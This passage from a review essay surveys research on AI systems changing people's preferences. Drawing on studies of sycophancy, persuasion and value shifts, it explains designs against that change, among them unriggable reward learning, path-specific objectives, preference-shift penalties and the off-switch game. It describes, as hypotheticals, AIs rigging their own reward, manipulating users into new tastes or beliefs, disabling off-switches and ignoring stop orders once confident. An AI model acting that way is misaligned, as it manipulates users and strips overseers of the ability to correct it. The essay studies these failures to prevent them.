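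Comparisons with people have a different weakness, because a gap between models' answers and people's may reflect some wider fault in the models. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) raises this concern and reports that models become more sycophantic when a conversation has emotional content. The concern also applies to the 49 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found.

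### Persuasion

Chatbots can also change minds by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) draws on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted political attitudes more than any of five groups of human persuaders, among them professional canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas older models had only matched them. Of the four models ranked in that paper, Claude Sonnet 4 had the strongest effect and Grok 4 the weakest.

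These results establish that the models are powerful persuaders, but they do not show how the persuasion works, because an attitude score rises by the same amount whatever the reason for the change. Somebody who changes their mind about the minimum wage may have learned a fact, which corrects an error. They may instead have believed a falsehood or responded to a clever framing, which creates or exploits an error. Or they may have come to care more about low-paid workers, which is a change in preference.

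### Whether AI changes what people want

Researchers have begun to look for changed preferences directly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted. They may also have learned something about chatbots without changing their preferences. Somebody who has always wanted a patient listener will choose differently after discovering that a chatbot is one.

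In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people used one of three AI systems as a thinking partner before making a judgement. The systems did not name any values or argue for a conclusion, yet afterwards people gave more weight to personal concerns when they reported their priorities. The shift was about as large as shifts researchers have produced by deliberately challenging people's values, but it had receded by the next task. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable effect. The two findings are compatible, since a conversation that leaves broad priorities unchanged might still change somebody's view of a particular moral question.

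A temporary shift can still matter if people make a decision before it fades. Suppose the student talks to a chatbot on Wednesday afternoon, comes away feeling that free evenings matter more than marks, goes to the party, and thinks otherwise by Thursday. An AI that learned the student's values from Wednesday's conversation would record a preference that it had helped to create and that the student no longer held. *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring people's values independently before they talk to the AI, or again after a delay. This would catch the student's temporary shift. It would help less with a lasting change, because people who have come to want something new will usually say so sincerely.

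## Designs meant to stop an AI from changing what people want

An accurate account of the student's preferences constrains an AI only if the AI's objective depends on those preferences and gives it no reward for changing them. People also need to be able to correct the AI, because the account will contain mistakes. Researchers have proposed several designs with these aims, but all of them assume developers can make an AI pursue the objective they choose, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

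### Learning that the AI cannot steer

An AI that is still learning its objective while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will value whichever career a parent recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so a child who values banking gets a reward of 10, while one who values medicine gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. This is rigging, because the child chooses the answer instead of learning it. The child would ask her even if doing so meant losing 1 point whatever the career, since 9 is still more than 1. Yet by the standards of either career, asking the father would have been better.

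Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is unriggable if the AI's actions make no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with. In symbols, for any history h so far, the sum

Σ P(h′ | h, π) e(h′)

is the same for every policy π the AI might follow. Here h′ runs over the complete histories, and e(h′) is the average of the reward functions the AI might have learned by the end of h′, weighted by their probabilities.

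The stronger property is being uninfluenceable. The reward function must then depend only on facts about the environment, which the AI can discover but not alter:

P(R | h′) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h′)

where μ runs over the possible environments. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals a settled fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the learning is unriggable, since the odds are even whomever the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent decides the matter whenever the two disagree.

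An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

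Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward function on what would have happened without the AI. If developers tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes down in an hour's time, it can write its own. Forging a reward function gains the AI nothing if developers instead tell it to maximise the one that person would have written had nobody switched the AI on.

Developers would have to define such a process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If people can modify it while the AI is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process can still be wrong. The term P(R | μ) turns facts about the world into preferences, so it contains the normative assumptions that cannot be learned from behaviour. For example, a rule that the student wants whatever they would have done without the AI is uninfluenceable, but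 following it leads to late papers.

### No credit for changes in the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an AI's reason to change people on purpose. They call a part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The AI gets credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

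In one illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. The redesigned robot evaluates every plan as if the person would stay on the path, so pushing does not raise the reward it calculates, and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

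Suppose the writing service earns 50 from the student. A term of flattering messages would cost 10 and make the student fond enough of the service to raise its earnings to 90. An ordinary AI sends the messages, because 90 − 10 = 80, which is more than 50. The redesigned AI calculates its earnings as if the student's fondness would not change, so it gets 50 − 10 = 40 and does not send them. But if the messages also contained reminders that brought in 15 for reasons unrelated to fondness, it would calculate 55 and send them, and as a side effect the student would become just as fond of the service.

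The design is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising, which a recommender would still show even if it were not designed to radicalise anyone.

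The AI also has to estimate how the person would have developed under some default course of action. Without further assumptions, experiments cannot measure the relevant effects beyond a single step, so developers would have to rely on simulations or approximations.

### Penalties for shifting people's tastes

A recommender could instead lose reward for changing what its users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose, to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then valued each item a user chose by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

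The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of these three values, and the others maximised only the first. Some recommenders planned for the long term, while the "short-term" ones considered only the next choice. The table shows the results for simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
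| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Users ended up with items that were worth nothing by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that a company earning money from engagement would have to accept. The higher sum is less informative, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

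These figures rely on knowing exactly how tastes change. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model for both training and evaluation, it still ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one. But it gave the unpenalised one a sum of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, so it was least accurate about the recommender that was most important to catch. They also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from manipulating users, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

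The penalty treats all but two kinds of development as suspect. The recommender would probably lose reward for a good recommendation that gave the student a lasting interest in history. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI that serves someone whose preferences can change. In its model, a person has a separate reward function for each state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

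One of their examples is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose each step in the example is a day. At first, Bob values a day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100. One day of exposure converts him, and from then on he values a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. An AI that adds up each day's value as Bob judges it on that day would compare, over three days,

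With conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Without them: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

and convert him. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a simple model in which the AI can change a person once and for all. If the AI can keep the changed person better satisfied on average than the original one, then over a long enough period this objective always favours the change.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, but it can create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

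The paper adapts another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man also called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. The table shows how each objective fails.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it has three days or more |
| The person at the end | It converts Bob even if it has only one day |
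| The person at the start | If Bob is already a believer, it keeps him one; it also pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | It pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | It usually does nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | It chooses clickbait and pushes Derek into poetry |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | They may choose the wrong one |
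| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | It often does nothing |

The last objective permits influence if every version of the person agrees it is an improvement. A tutor or therapist might sometimes meet this condition, but a single version that objected strongly enough could rule out any help.

Current training methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. A recommender that maximises clicks over time relies on the user's judgement at each moment. In RLHF, people usually judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare RLHF to an objective that relies on the person's judgement at the end of the interaction.

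### Deference through uncertainty

An AI that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot with a plan and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain whether the plan does that. If the person reaches for the switch, that is evidence against the plan, so the robot does better by not disabling the switch.

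Suppose an AI has a plan for reorganising the student's week, worth 1 to the student if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The student can veto it but judges such plans correctly only 80 per cent of the time. If the AI is 70 per cent confident in the plan, going ahead is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, and letting the student decide is worth 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.50.

| AI's confidence in the plan | Value of going ahead | Value of letting the student decide |
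|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In this example, the AI defers as long as the student's judgement is more reliable than its own.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers the person's preferences from those orders and does what it thinks the person would like best. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct, the best version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better if the person is not perfectly rational, because it can disobey mistaken orders. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available.

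This leads to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites. Once an AI has learned all it can about what the student wants, it learns nothing new from an order to stop, so it has no reason to comply. Ignoring the order may be good for the student if the AI has learned the right preferences, but it may be just as confident in the wrong ones, and then the student can no longer stop it. Separating preferences from biases does not remove this danger and may make it arise sooner, because an AI that can classify orders as mistakes has a reason to ignore them.

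Milli and colleagues simulated some of these errors. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned to do as well as possible. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. The student's wish to make their own decisions would be easy to leave out.

The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain them. If the model often fails to explain them, it is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This safeguard improved the results when the model was incomplete and did not worsen them when the model was complete. The researchers recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

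According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an AI will defer to people only if its uncertainty is well calibrated and it regards their interventions as a reasonably rational guide to what they want. If it could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The paper also cites a finding by Ryan Carey that an AI with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality may resist correction even in this framework.

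*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the approach's principles, including that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because pressing a switch is behaviour and the student may have pressed it by mistake.

Some researchers would rather not rely on an AI's uncertainty about its objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a person. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts changes to it and shuts down on request. But the original goal would still have to ensure that people knew enough to make that request at the right time. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an AI that has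 no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. Such an AI would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Banning an AI from influencing people at all would be impractical, so it needs some way to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences by interacting with the world, including with AI systems. Even making a choice can lead someone to value the chosen option more. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding people to their current values could deprive them of experiences that would have changed those values. It also predicts that well-aligned assistants will have more influence because people will trust them more.

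Kanwal and Tran propose that changes in people's values should be coherent, "reflectively endorsed", based on good information, protected from manipulation and empowering. These conditions are sensible but hard to apply. Protecting people from manipulation requires knowing what counts as manipulation, and endorsement is hard to use as a test because Bob endorses his new views once he has them. What people say they value may also mislead an AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that some people answer questions about their values with political slogans, and an AI may be unable to tell whether a slogan expresses a considered view or loyalty to a group.

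Carroll and colleagues use another example to argue that no general formula can separate acceptable from unacceptable influence on preferences. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more, even when she is tired. Her reward functions are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet any objective based only on states, actions and rewards must score the two cases the same.

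As with the impossibility theorem, the missing information is normative, and separating preferences from biases would supply some of it. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob the believer is mistaken about the facts. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of having the AI judge his days by what he would think of them with correct beliefs. An AI that did this would not convert him. Diana's case depends on whether tiredness biases her judgement or gives her a good reason to prefer rest.

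Derek, by contrast, already knows that poetry would not make him happy, and he may not be mistaken either before or after he becomes a poet. An AI that knew his preferences from both times, with every bias removed, would still have to decide which to serve.

The two problems also differ because whether a method of influence exploits a bias does not determine whether people consider it legitimate. Coercive brain surgery, one of the overrides that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, does not exploit a bias, but hardly anyone would call it legitimate. Automatic enrolment in a pension relies on inertia, yet many people find it acceptable. Separating preferences from biases would therefore settle only some disputes about influence.

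People's preferences about being influenced could help with the rest. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a reward function can also rate changes from one reward function to another. The student could then allow reminders and forbid flattery. But an AI could change these preferences too. Rules the student set before the AI had any influence would be safe from tampering, but the student might later have good reasons to disagree with them.
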